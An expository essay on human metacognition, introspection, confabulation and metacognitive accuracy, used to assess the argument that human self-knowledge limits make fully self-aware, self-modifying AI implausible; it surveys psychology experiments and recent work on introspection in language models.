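# Human metacognition and the prospects for self-aware, self-modifying machines

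## Metacognition, self-modification and the argument from human limits

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive processes. For example, a reader may realise that none of a page has sunk in and read it again. Psychologists have studied this capacity under that name since the 1970s, and computer scientists have tried to build versions of it into machines. People are aware of only part of their own thinking, find it tiring to monitor, and struggle to change their mental habits. These limits suggest an argument about artificial intelligence: if human minds cannot fully know or remake themselves, perhaps no machine could either. Whether the argument works depends on what "know" and "remake" mean, and on where the human limits come from.

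### Monitoring up, control down

The usual description of metacognition comes from Nelson and Narens's *Metamemory* (1990), a theory of how people manage their own learning and remembering. It divides cognition into two levels. The object level carries out the task, which for a reader means recognising words, joining them into sentences and storing the gist. The meta-level holds a model of how the task is going. Monitoring sends information from the object level to the meta-level and changes the model when, for example, the sentences stop making sense. Control sends information back down to start, continue or stop an action at the object level, or to change the process itself, as when the reader slows down and begins again.

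Nelson and Narens compare monitoring and control to listening and speaking on a telephone handset. Speaking does not tell you what is happening at the other end, and deciding to reread a passage does not tell you whether rereading helped, so control needs a separate channel for monitoring. The meta-level also contains a model of the object level, but not the reverse. Two heads of department who discuss their departments exchange information, but neither is at a higher level than the other. A time traveller who can watch history but not alter it has monitoring without control. The requirement for a model rests on Conant and Ashby's 1970 argument that a system must have a model of a changing process to steer it towards a goal. If they were right, self-control of any sophistication requires some self-knowledge.

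A student revising for an exam goes through the same loop over hours. She decides how well she needs to know each item, judges how well she knows it now, picks a strategy, studies, and judges again. She stops when she judges that she has reached the target, which can happen before she actually has. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, college students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly, but they recalled 49% of the items. They had only one study session per item, so the figure may exaggerate the problem for people who return to their notes. Nelson and Narens suggest that people sometimes misjudge what they know because they check what is still in short-term memory, while the exam will draw on long-term memory.

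Monitoring of this sort relies on cues. A common one is ease of processing, which often accompanies correct recall and perception, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition*. In hurried reasoning, however, it misleads people, because the fluency of a response creates an illusion that the response is right. Nelson and Narens accept that introspective reports contain distortions and study them as an optics specialist studies a telescope, to find out where it is accurate and where it distorts. They also insist that distorted monitoring still guides behaviour. For example, a student who wrongly believes she knows the material stops studying.

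The two levels carry over to machines fairly easily. *Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026) describes a Sudoku program in which one neural network fills in the grid, another flags the entries that look wrong, and a conventional solver corrects them. Like a person's feeling of rightness, the flags come without an explanation. They don't have to be very accurate to be useful. In a system for correcting a language model's mathematics, fewer than half of the flags marked real errors (a precision of 0.488), yet the system's overall accuracy reached 0.877. Shakarian finds much less work on control in the human sense, which means deciding how much effort a problem deserves and when to give up.

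### Introspection and privileged access

When the reader notices that she is lost, she is also introspecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes introspection as a way of learning that must, at a minimum, produce judgments about a mind rather than the outside world, about one's own mind only, and about what is going on in it now or was a moment ago. A student who fails a quiz and concludes that she never understood the chapter has learnt something about herself, but she has not introspected, because her teacher could have learnt it the same way. Philosophers disagree about whether introspection must also be direct, whether it must detect a state that already existed, and whether it takes special effort. Metacognitive monitoring is a broader notion, since parts of the brain may track other parts without any act of reflection.

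Introspection gives a person privileged access to her own mental states, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* defines as being better placed than anyone else to know about them. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a paper on language models, gives the everyday example that people know whether they are hungry without having to observe their own behaviour.

This is a weaker claim than infallibility, the view that nobody can be wrong about her own mental states, or self-intimation, the view that nobody can have a mental state without noticing it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers and psychologists now almost uniformly reject infallibility. The philosopher Paul Churchland gave a counterexample in which torturers press a hot iron to a spy's back nineteen times and then, secretly, an ice cube. The spy expects pain and at first mistakes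 the cold for it. David Armstrong challenged self-intimation with the example of a long-distance truck driver who "comes to" at night and realises that he has been driving for some time without being aware of what he was doing. A person can make both kinds of mistake and still know more about her own mind than a bystander does.

Machines call for a stricter test, because a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it) can talk plausibly about itself using general knowledge about such programs. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a deliberately lightweight definition: a model introspects if it accurately describes one of its internal states and a causal process links that state to the description. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues,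 2025) offers a counterexample. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. If he then correctly announces that he has a fever, he satisfies the lightweight definition, although anyone in the room could have read the same thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require that the system obtain the information by a more reliable process than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

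That definition suits the present question better, since a system gains nothing from looking inward if any outsider could match its self-reports with the same effort. It may still be too broad. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection in the strong sense also requires a representation about another representation. A language model that labels a film review as hostile uses its internal states, but it does so in every task, and nobody concludes that it has inspected them. They draw a comparison with programming, where an ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. It is still unclear whether current language models have even the weaker property of privileged access, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for it as mixed.

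### Self-awareness as function and as experience

Even if a machine met all of these conditions, it could still be unclear whether it feels anything. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which sets out a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, distinguishes three things that the everyday word "awareness" can cover. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, meaning there is something it is like to be in a state. Access consciousness is the availability of information across a system for reasoning, report and action. Self-consciousness is awareness of oneself as the subject of experience, and it can overlap with either of the others. A machine might acquire a concept of itself that it could reason and talk about, but whether it had any experience would be a separate question.

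Functional self-awareness means accurate information about oneself that guides behaviour. A laptop that registers its falling battery and dims its screen has a very small amount of it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a similar definition of introspection by the philosophers Kammerer and Frankish, in which a system represents its current mental states in a form it can use to control what it does next. In *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) define metacognition in AI as a capacity to monitor, evaluate, control and adapt one's own activity, and they explicitly exclude conscious introspection. *AI Awareness* (2025) suggests that self-awareness may be rooted in self-representation and embodiment, and not necessarily in subjective experience.

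Not everyone thinks that the functions of consciousness can ultimately exist without experience. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) leaves open whether a machine that reproduced every function of human consciousness would have experiences or would be a philosophical "zombie", outwardly the same as a conscious being but without experience. The argument from human limits does not depend on the answer, because it concerns missing information, effort and failed attempts at change, which are all functional matters. Someone convinced that no computer will ever feel anything could accept or reject the argument.

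### What counts as self-modification

Self-modification is a lasting change in how a system works, produced by the system's own operation. A reader who goes back to the top of the page is not modifying herself in this sense, because she changes what she is doing but not how she reads. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) provides a vocabulary for describing self-modification in both people and machines.

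In an ordinary dynamical system, the state x changes from one moment to the next by a law that stays put: xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ). To describe self-modification, Koch lets the system's organisation O change as well:

(xₜ₊₁, Oₜ₊₁) = F(xₜ, Oₜ, Wₜ), where Oₜ = (Φₜ, Mₜ, Nₜ)

W denotes the surrounding world, Φ the set of rules by which the system functions, and M the mechanisms that can alter those rules. N is the evaluation criterion the system uses to decide whether to keep an alteration.

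Whether a change counts as self-modification then depends on the system boundary, the stated line between the system and its surroundings. Engineers train a neural network with an optimiser, a procedure that adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce its errors. If the boundary encloses only the network, the optimiser changes it from outside, but a larger system that includes the optimiser changes itself. Both descriptions are legitimate, but Koch warns against switching between them, because widening the boundary changes which system is being described without giving the network any new power over itself.

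Koch sorts changes into four regimes according to how deep they reach.

| Regime | What changes | Human example | Machine example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed | Nothing in the organisation | Pulling a hand back from a hot surface, over one brief episode | An automaton that follows a fixed table of transitions |
| 2. Local | A low-level rule | A learned association growing stronger | A network's weights, if the optimiser lies inside the boundary |
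| 3. Structural | A control rule or learning mechanism | Switching to a new rule for sorting cards | A search over network designs, if the search program lies inside the boundary |
| 4. Evaluative | The evaluation criterion | An experience that transforms a person's preferences (suggestive only) | No uncontroversial case |

Simple conditioning is a local change, because it alters the strength of an association but not the rule that updates it. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, the strength V changes on each trial by ΔV = αβ(λ − V), so V gradually approaches a ceiling λ at a rate set by α and β. Gradient descent likewise updates a network's weights θ by θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ), a step of size η down the slope of the error measure L, while L and the update procedure stay the same.

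Structural change alters the procedure itself. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by a rule such as colour until the examiner changes the rule without saying so and starts marking the old answers wrong. Switching to the new rule reorganises the task, whereas conditioning would only strengthen or weaken a response. Some people with frontal lobe damage keep sorting by the old rule. Koch's machine example is the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, which rewrites its own code for making improvements. Its selection criteria still come from outside, so it does not belong to the evaluative regime.

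That last regime, reflexive evaluative change, has few examples in people or machines. Metacognitive therapy works on beliefs such as "worrying protects me". A patient who gives up that belief has made a structural change, but the change is evaluative only if she had been using the belief to decide which other changes to accept. The transformative experiences described by the philosopher L. A. Paul come closer, because people sometimes choose an experience knowing that it will change what they want in ways they cannot foresee. Designers, rather than the AI systems themselves, generally change the reward or feedback that shapes a model. Koch treats reflexive evaluative change as a research hypothesis that has not been established in people or machines. Part of the difficulty is that a system can judge a new criterion only by a standard that stays fixed during the judgment.

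How deep a change goes doesn't depend on whether the system represents what it is changing. Koch calls a change reflexive if a representation of its target helps bring it about, and blind if not. Conditioning can be blind. A reader who notices that she always skips the diagrams, and trains herself to redraw each one from memory, has changed her habit reflexively. For reflexive change, a system must be able to use its self-description as well as have one. A woman with a complete map of the connections in her brain could not use it to adjust a single synapse, but software can use a description of itself. In 3-LISP, a programming language that Brian Smith described in 1984, a program's representation of its own interpreter (the machinery that runs it) can take part in running the program.

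A system's access to itself also differs from its designer's access to it. An engineer can read and overwrite any weight in a network, but the network may neither represent nor control any of its weights. An ordinary language model's weights, for example, generally do not change when it answers a question. A person is in roughly the opposite position, since she can state her goals but a neuroscientist could not readily locate them in her brain. An engineer's access to a machine's code therefore does not show that the machine knows itself.

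### The argument and its weakest premise

The argument from human limits can now take a form precise enough to test:

1. People see little of their own mental processing.
2. Monitoring one's own thinking is costly.
3. People change the way they think only with difficulty.
4. These limits come from something that any mind must share.
5. Therefore a fully self-aware, self-modifying AI is implausible.

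No human is close to being fully self-aware or fully self-modifying. A fully self-aware system would have an accurate model of all its own workings, and a fully self-modifying one could use that model to change any part of itself, including its evaluation criterion.

The opening premises are fairly well supported. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no major contemporary philosopher holds that introspection reaches the whole mind, and the early stages of vision and the detection of speech sounds are standard examples of processes it does not reach. People also misreport the causes of their own choices. On the effort that thinking requires, Shakarian notes that psychologists call human beings "cognitive misers" because they are reluctant to exert mental effort. Ji and colleagues point to parallel work in computer science, dating back to the late 1980s, on how a machine with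 limited resources should weigh the value of further computation against the resources it would use. Anyone who has tried to stop worrying by deciding to knows that changing oneself is difficult. How severe each limit is remains an empirical question, but a sceptic about the argument can accept all three premises in some form.

The first three premises describe one species with one kind of brain, and only the fourth extends their claims to machines. Whether the fourth is true depends on where each limit comes from, and there are three possible sources.

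If a limit comes from logic, it holds for every system of the relevant kind, however cleverly the system is built and however much time and memory it has. The natural candidate is the idea that nothing can contain a complete model of itself. If a human limit has a logical source like this, the fourth premise is true of it. But a proof that complete self-knowledge is impossible would not rule out a machine that knew vastly more about itself than any person does.

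A limit may instead come from scarce resources. Any physical system that uses time or energy to monitor itself has less left for its main task, so machines will face some version of this limit too, though not necessarily one as strict as the human limit. More memory, faster hardware or more efficient monitoring would raise it, so the fourth premise then supports a claim about resource use, not impossibility.

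Or the limit may come from how evolution and development happened to build the human brain. People cannot inspect the early stages of their own vision, but that does not mean an artificial visual system must make those stages inaccessible to the rest of the machine. If the limit comes from how the brain was built, the fourth premise is false, although engineers could still build a particular machine with the same limit.

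Two thought experiments help to tell these apart. If a limit would remain even with unlimited time and memory, scarcity does not explain it. If it would disappear in a system with the same resources but a different design, construction explains it. Many human limits will turn out to have both causes. The students who stopped studying too early may have been saving effort, which is a matter of resources, or they may have mistaken what was in short-term memory for lasting knowledge, which is a matter of how human memory works. A recall score of 49% is compatible with either explanation, and under either one, a machine with a different memory would have no reason to stop at the same point.

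## What people can report about the causes of their own choices

The argument from human limits begins with the claim that people are aware of little of their own mental processing. Much of the evidence concerns everyday choices, because psychologists can sometimes establish what influenced a choice and compare it with the chooser's explanation. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected such comparisons and concluded that people know what they think but have little or no direct access to how they came to think it.

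### Products, causes and plausible theories

Nisbett and Wilson accept that a person has private knowledge of her past, her current sensations, what she is paying attention to, and what she feels and plans. But they argue that she lacks access to the process that leads from a stimulus to a judgment, a choice or the solution to a problem. If a friend asks why she enjoyed a party, she may answer that she liked the people there. On their view, she found this answer by thinking of a plausible reason why anyone enjoys a party, and perhaps checking that none of her enemies were there, rather than by looking back at the causes of her enjoyment. People arrive at correct explanations in the same way as incorrect ones, but in those cases the plausible reason happens to be the actual one.

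In their best-known experiment, the researchers posed as consumer surveyors and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered, and many looked worried that they had misunderstood the question. The researchers had not planned to study position; they had been trying, without success, to influence people with the smell of the garments.

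In another experiment, on word associations, 81 male psychology students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and then answered prompts such as one to name a detergent. Across eight such prompts, memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. When the experimenters asked about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that these had probably had an effect, but their reports did not match the real effect. For some target words nobody reported an influence, and for others the number of people who reported one was more than twice the number the researchers estimated had been influenced.

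The students' explanations may still have been true. If a cue raises the rate of naming Tide from 10% to 20%, about half of the students who named it would have done so anyway, and a student whose mother used Tide may have correctly identified one cause while missing another. Nisbett and Wilson concede this, and also that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argue that the evidence does not hold up when analysed for demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that suggest to participants how they ought to answer. Nisbett and Wilson had also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results cannot show how often people are wrong in general, though they were no better at predicting which stimuli would matter than the participants were at reporting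 it.

A more basic objection is that the stocking study did not test introspection. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with the psychological causes of that process, and have mistaken reasoning and retrospection for introspection. A shopper might be well aware of comparing two stockings and finding one finer, yet have no idea that its position made it seem so. When an interviewer then asks for her reasons, she has to work out a cause, and her answer reveals little about whether she could observe her thinking as it happened.

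The objection defends introspection by narrowing what it covers. This is less useful to a shopper who wants to correct her own bias, because she needs to know about the position effect, whatever philosophers call that knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that such effects exist only because people are unaware of them, since anyone who noticed one would try to compensate.

### The observer test

If people explain their choices by applying common theories, a stranger with the same theories should explain those choices equally well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this in an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details, including whether the file described the applicant as attractive, praised her academic record or mentioned that she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The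 readers rated her on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the file guessed how such details would affect such ratings.

| Rating | Correlation between readers' reports and the real effects | Correlation between readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
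| How much the reader liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers accurately reported what had shaped their ratings of intelligence, but so did the observers, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the real effects. On the other three ratings, the readers' reports were almost worthless, and their errors were much like the observers'. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that an accurate self-report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. Nearly fifty years later, Song and colleagues built their definition of introspection for machines on the same idea.

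Critics replied that the experiment used unsuitable statistical tests and that a reanalysis showed some introspective access. Adair and Spinner considered the comparison with observers confounded. Two people can reach the same answer in different ways, so agreement between readers and observers does not prove that the readers never introspected. The correlations also compare group averages, so they cannot show whether a particular reader knew what had influenced her. A convincing test would have to model each person's choices separately.

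### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues tried the bolder method of changing the choice itself. Participants looked at photographs of two faces and said which they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but on a few trials used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected one instead. Participants pointed out only 13% of these swaps at the time. In most of the other cases they gave reasons for a choice they had not made, and some of the reasons fitted only the face they had rejected. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had originally picked wore none.

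Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness. It also occurred in later experiments with tastes, smells, textures and voices, and with answers to moral and political questionnaires. In some experiments, people's preferences afterwards shifted towards the option they had wrongly accepted as their choice.

People who say nothing about a swap may still have noticed it. In late 2025, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues published *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, which describes a computerised experiment in which 41 people chose between colour photographs. In eight trials, each participant was shown the rejected photograph as if it were the chosen one. Participants had five seconds to look at the picture before explaining their choice. They reported 56% of the swaps immediately. When the researchers later revealed the trick and asked which trials had been swapped, participants identified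 83% of the swaps they had not reported. Guessing cannot explain much of this, because they rarely picked a trial without a swap. Their pupils also widened after unreported swaps, a common sign of surprise. Ten participants never objected during the trials. Nine of them said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had gone along with it and supplied reasons.

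A confabulated account is sincere, so someone who knowingly defends the wrong picture is cooperating rather than confabulating. The results were less reassuring in a second experiment, in which 23 people chose between black-and-white photographs of women's faces and afterwards identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported. Strangers' faces are hard to remember, so poor memory may explain this as much as poor self-knowledge does. The participants' pupils also widened, but researchers dispute what this means. Pärnamets and colleagues, who had observed the same response in 2023, attributed it to mental effort without awareness. A computer task also gives people reasons to stay silent that a conjuring trick does not, such as the possibility that they pressed the wrong key or that the software failed. Nobody therefore knows how many of the participants who stayed silent in 2005 had been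 fooled.

Some confabulation probably remains, and it seems to depend on how firm the original choice was. In *People confabulate with high confidence*, Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021) showed 30 people superimposed pictures of a face and a spiral and let them choose which to attend to. A computer inferred each choice from electrodes on the scalp, then displayed the inferred picture or, on a quarter of the trials, the other one. Participants' reports of what they had attended to matched the computer's inference 71% of the time when they were shown the inferred picture and 57% when they were shown the other. When shown the other picture, they were more confident if they reported having attended to it than if they did not, although confidence normally rises with accuracy.

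For each trial, the researchers divided the strength of the brain signal in favour of the choice by its variability. Participants followed the false cue more often when this ratio was low, and the ratio was lower for false reports made with high confidence than for those made with low confidence. Rebouillat and colleagues infer that people weigh internal evidence and external cues by how reliable each is. A person with a firm preference discounts a false cue, but someone who hardly had a preference may accept the cued choice as her own. This would explain why swaps of familiar things seldom go unnoticed. In one experiment that Grassi and colleagues cite, children choosing between chocolate brands they knew caught about 85% of the swaps.

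The study's weak point is that the computer identified the attended picture correctly only 78% of the time in training. When it was wrong, the supposedly false cue showed the picture the person had actually attended to, and her confident, truthful answer counted as a confabulation. The researchers found no link between weak signals and decoding errors in practice trials, but some of the apparent confabulations were probably still due to the computer's mistakes.

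Experimenters can be surer of the true cause of a choice when they study split-brain patients. Surgeons have sometimes treated these patients' severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient two pictures at once. The picture of a chicken's claw reached only his left hemisphere, which produces speech in most people, and the picture of a snowy scene reached only his right. When he chose matching pictures, his right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. He explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The snow had guided his left hand, but information about it could not reach the areas that produced his explanation. His failure of self-knowledge clearly came from the cut connection,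 although the evidence for such failures comes from a small number of unusual patients.

### What choosers know and observers do not

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence on the other side. It reports five studies with 1,144 people in total. In three of the studies, each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table listed nine attributes of each option, such as a home's size, kitchen and nearby traffic. The instructions told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not warn them that they would have to report on it.

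The researchers then worked out from the choices how each person had decided. In the textbook model, a person gives each attribute a weight w and picks the option with the higher value:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where x₁ to x₉ are the option's scores on the nine attributes. Many people simplify. They may decide on a single attribute, give equal weight to everything they care about, or note which option is better on each attribute and ignore by how much. When the researchers fitted these models to the choices, only 40% of participants turned out to have used the full weighted sum. Studies in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everybody used it, so they probably misjudged people who correctly described a short cut.

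Participants' stated weights correlated with the fitted weights at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in the two studies of homes, and at 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the people choosing homes relied on one attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding everyone who did so lowered the three averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants found it harder to identify their method. In the three studies, 35%, 36% and 47% correctly reported the whole combination of shortcuts they had or had not used, compared with about 17% by guessing.

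These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the task with homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the weights. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by three of them. Senior academics were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. But the experts' average forecast for the method was almost exactly right.

High accuracy alone would not have persuaded Nisbett and Wilson. They knew of earlier studies in which stockbrokers and clinical psychologists reported with some success how heavily they weighed different factors, but they suspected that these professionals were reciting rules from their training. Similarly, someone who has just picked the larger home ninety times out of a hundred can infer from those choices, without introspection, that size matters to her. To find out how well an outsider could do with the same evidence, Morris and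 colleagues recruited observers, showed each one all of an earlier participant's choices, and paid them according to how accurately they reported that person's weights and method.

The choosers were more accurate than the observers, even though they received no bonus for accuracy. Their average correlation was higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, and their stated weights explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights for homes and five times as much for films. They were also 24% to 35% more likely to identify the whole method. By outperforming the observers, ordinary people passed the test that Nisbett and Wilson had set. Subtracting the differences in correlation from the choosers' averages leaves the observers with about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, so anyone who watches people choose can learn much of what they know about their choices.

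A chooser may have private information that does not come from introspection. She may remember an earlier search for a flat, or have long believed that she hates small homes. Nisbett and Wilson had allowed that such knowledge could give a person an advantage. Morris and colleagues found that accuracy was unrelated to experience of choosing homes or films, and that observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in background. Both findings count against private knowledge as the explanation but do not rule it out.

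The questions also covered only influences labeled in the table. Nobody asked participants whether the order of the rows, the equivalent of the stockings' position, had affected them. A person could score perfectly on this task and still deny a position effect in a shop, so the 1977 and 2025 results are compatible. Morris and colleagues propose linking the two results by introducing subtle visual cues that change how people choose, then testing whether people can report the change.

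Most real decisions are not laid out in tables, and people may be less candid or less perceptive about choices that reveal a social prejudice. People's accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. None of the measures the researchers collected, including people's ratings of their own self-insight, predicted who would do well.

### Interpretation, inner sense and working memory

Philosophers and psychologists explain this mixture of success and failure in different ways. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), Peter Carruthers argues that people understand themselves with the same faculty that they use to interpret others. A person has to infer her own judgments and decisions from sensory material, which includes her visible behaviour, inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings. When this material is misleading, as it was for the split-brain patient, the inference is wrong but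 feels the same as a correct one. Carruthers can also explain the choosers' advantage over observers. Someone who silently remarks "too small" while reading the table has evidence that no observer can see.

Others think that the mind has a dedicated inner sense, which detects its own states somewhat as the eyes detect objects. David Armstrong, who devised the example of the absent-minded truck driver, held a view of this kind. An inner sense readily explains why choosers know more than observers, but it is harder to use it to explain why people who lack the relevant information don't notice that they lack it. Defenders of the view can answer that the inner sense detects only some states, and that people interpret themselves to identify the rest. If so, the inner-sense and interpretive accounts predict many of the same results. The existence of a person who could read her own mind normally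 but not other people's would support the inner-sense account, but researchers disagree about whether there are any such cases.

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue that people can report what they are attending to in short-term memory, the small store of information in current use that psychologists now usually call working memory. If a question concerns something that never entered this store, people can only infer an answer. The timing and wording of the question therefore matter. Someone who thinks aloud while solving a problem can report each thought as it occurs. If she is instead asked after dozens of problems how she generally solved them, she must piece together an answer from what she still remembers. By then, practice may also have made some steps so automatic that they no longer pass through working memory.

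Ericsson and Simon also describe a way to tell memory from inference. A problem-solver who merely agrees that she used subgoals may be guessing. But if she immediately names particular subgoals that fit the other evidence about her solution, it is hard to see how she could do so without remembering them.

Their account fits the stocking study, in which shoppers had no reason to attend to position, and the success of people whom Morris and colleagues had told to watch how they were choosing. The word-pair experiment shows that the account needs careful wording. The students had attended to "ocean" and "moon" and could still recall them, but they had never attended to the effect of those words on their choice of detergent. Remembering a cause is not enough if its connection to the result is missing from memory. The account also leaves open how the mind turns the contents of working memory into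 a report, so it is compatible with either Carruthers's theory or an inner sense.

### Which processes people can report

People are most reliable about processes whose steps are themselves conscious, such as mental arithmetic. They are fairly good at reporting how they weighed labelled attributes in a slow, repeated choice, and less good at reporting the shortcuts they used. Nobody can describe how the visual system uses converging lines to judge depth, or how a name comes to mind. An acquaintance of Nisbett and Wilson insisted that he knew how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same, but this does not explain how he remembered his uncle's surname.

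People are also poor at detecting influences that seem irrelevant to the choice, such as the order of the options or the presence of other people. In experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, people were less likely to help someone in distress when others were present, but they persistently denied that the others had affected them. In principle, a person could look for such an effect by comparing records of her own behaviour in different conditions, much as the experimenters compared different groups of people. People usually keep no such records and have no reason to suspect that they need them, whereas the obstacle to reporting on early vision is more likely to be the design of the brain.

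People often can't say how a sudden solution came to them, just as they can't say how they retrieved a name. In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Most said that it had just dawned on them, and even under persistent questioning fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord. Maier also gave some people a hint he had found to be useless, a weight twirling on a cord, before the real one. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the moving cord had helped.

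## How accurately people judge their own performance

People who cannot say why they gave an answer may still have a good idea of whether it is right. Psychologists can test these judgments more strictly than explanations, because in many tasks they know the correct answer. In a typical experiment, a participant sees a 7 × 7 grid of Xs and Os, decides which letter appears more often, and rates her confidence from 1 to 4. After several hundred grids, the experimenter can see whether she was more confident when she was right.

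The correlation between confidence and accuracy, the obvious summary of self-knowledge, also depends on skill. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, points out that if someone is guessing at most of the grids, even perfect insight into her own mind would not tell her which guesses are right. The correlation also shifts with a person's general tendency to give high or low confidence ratings. If she rates nearly everything a 1, she has no lower rating left for an answer she suspects is wrong. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures on existing data and found both problems. Making the task easier raised the correlation with an effect size of 1.34, and recoding the ratings to make people look more confident raised it with an effect size of 0.81. Both effects are large by the usual convention in psychology,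 which sets the threshold at 0.8.

### From hits and false alarms to the M-ratio

The standard measure begins by scoring the answers themselves. Count a hit when the participant answers "X" to a grid with more Xs, and a false alarm when she answers "X" to a grid with more Os. Her sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is then:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The formula comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that the amount of evidence a participant gets from each type of grid varies along a bell curve. d′ is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. A participant who says "X" whenever she is in doubt will have more hits but also more false alarms, so d′ stays roughly the same.

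Suppose her hit rate is 0.84 and her false-alarm rate is 0.16. Then d′ is 1.0 − (−1.0), or about 2.0. If she sees equal numbers of both types of grid, she is right 84% of the time.

Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau extended the method to confidence by imagining an ideal self-judge, whose confidence depends on exactly the same evidence as her answers. Meta-d′ is the d′ that this ideal judge would need in order to produce the confidence ratings the participant actually gave. A computer finds it by trying different values until the predicted ratings for right and wrong answers match the real ones. Dividing by d′ corrects for skill:

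M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

If the participant's meta-d′ is 1.4, her M-ratio is 1.4 / 2.0 = 0.70. Some of the evidence that guided her answers was lost or degraded before she rated her confidence. Suppose she feels sure of 59% of her right answers. Under the model, she would also feel sure of 26% of her wrong answers, compared with 14% if her M-ratio were 1, so she gets less warning of her mistakes.

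The M-ratio measures how well people can tell which of their answers are more likely to be wrong. The college students who stopped studying too early were overconfident, but they might still have known which items they were most likely to forget. So her M-ratio of 0.70 doesn't mean that she is overconfident, or that 30% of her confidence ratings are wrong.

### Typical values and sources of loss

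Guggenmos calculated M-ratios from the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments that then contained 145 datasets. Among people who completed at least 400 trials and performed clearly above chance, the median was about 0.8. Most people therefore lose some, but not most, of the information between answer and confidence rating. About 2.4% of the values were negative, meaning that those people tended to be more confident when they were wrong, and 4% were above 1.5. In studies with fewer than 200 trials per person, these shares rose to 4% and 10%, which suggests that many extreme values are measurement error.

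Some ratios above 1 are genuine. A participant who keeps thinking about the grid after pressing a key may realise that she chose the wrong letter. Her low confidence then reflects evidence that arrived too late to affect her answer. *Confirmation bias is adaptive when coupled with efficient metacognition* adds that the brain may gather related evidence in parallel that influences confidence but not the choice. Self-monitoring can therefore be better than the decision it evaluates, provided it draws on evidence that the decision did not use.

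Researchers can also inflate the ratio by accident when they mix easy and difficult trials. The participant can tell that some grids are harder and lowers her confidence on those, but the standard analysis treats all the grids as equally hard, so it overestimates her insight.

When the ratio is below 1, the confidence judgement may be a noisy reading of the evidence, or the evidence may have faded from working memory before the person gave a rating. *Think twice* reports an experiment in which people rated their confidence in the same decision twice. The average of the two ratings was more informative than the first alone, probably because averaging partly cancelled the independent noise in each. The paper also discusses "confidence leak", in which a person's confidence on one trial carries over into the next. At least some of the loss therefore comes from the way people compute confidence,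 and a second rating can recover part of it. Researchers disagree about whether burdening working memory with another task makes the loss worse.

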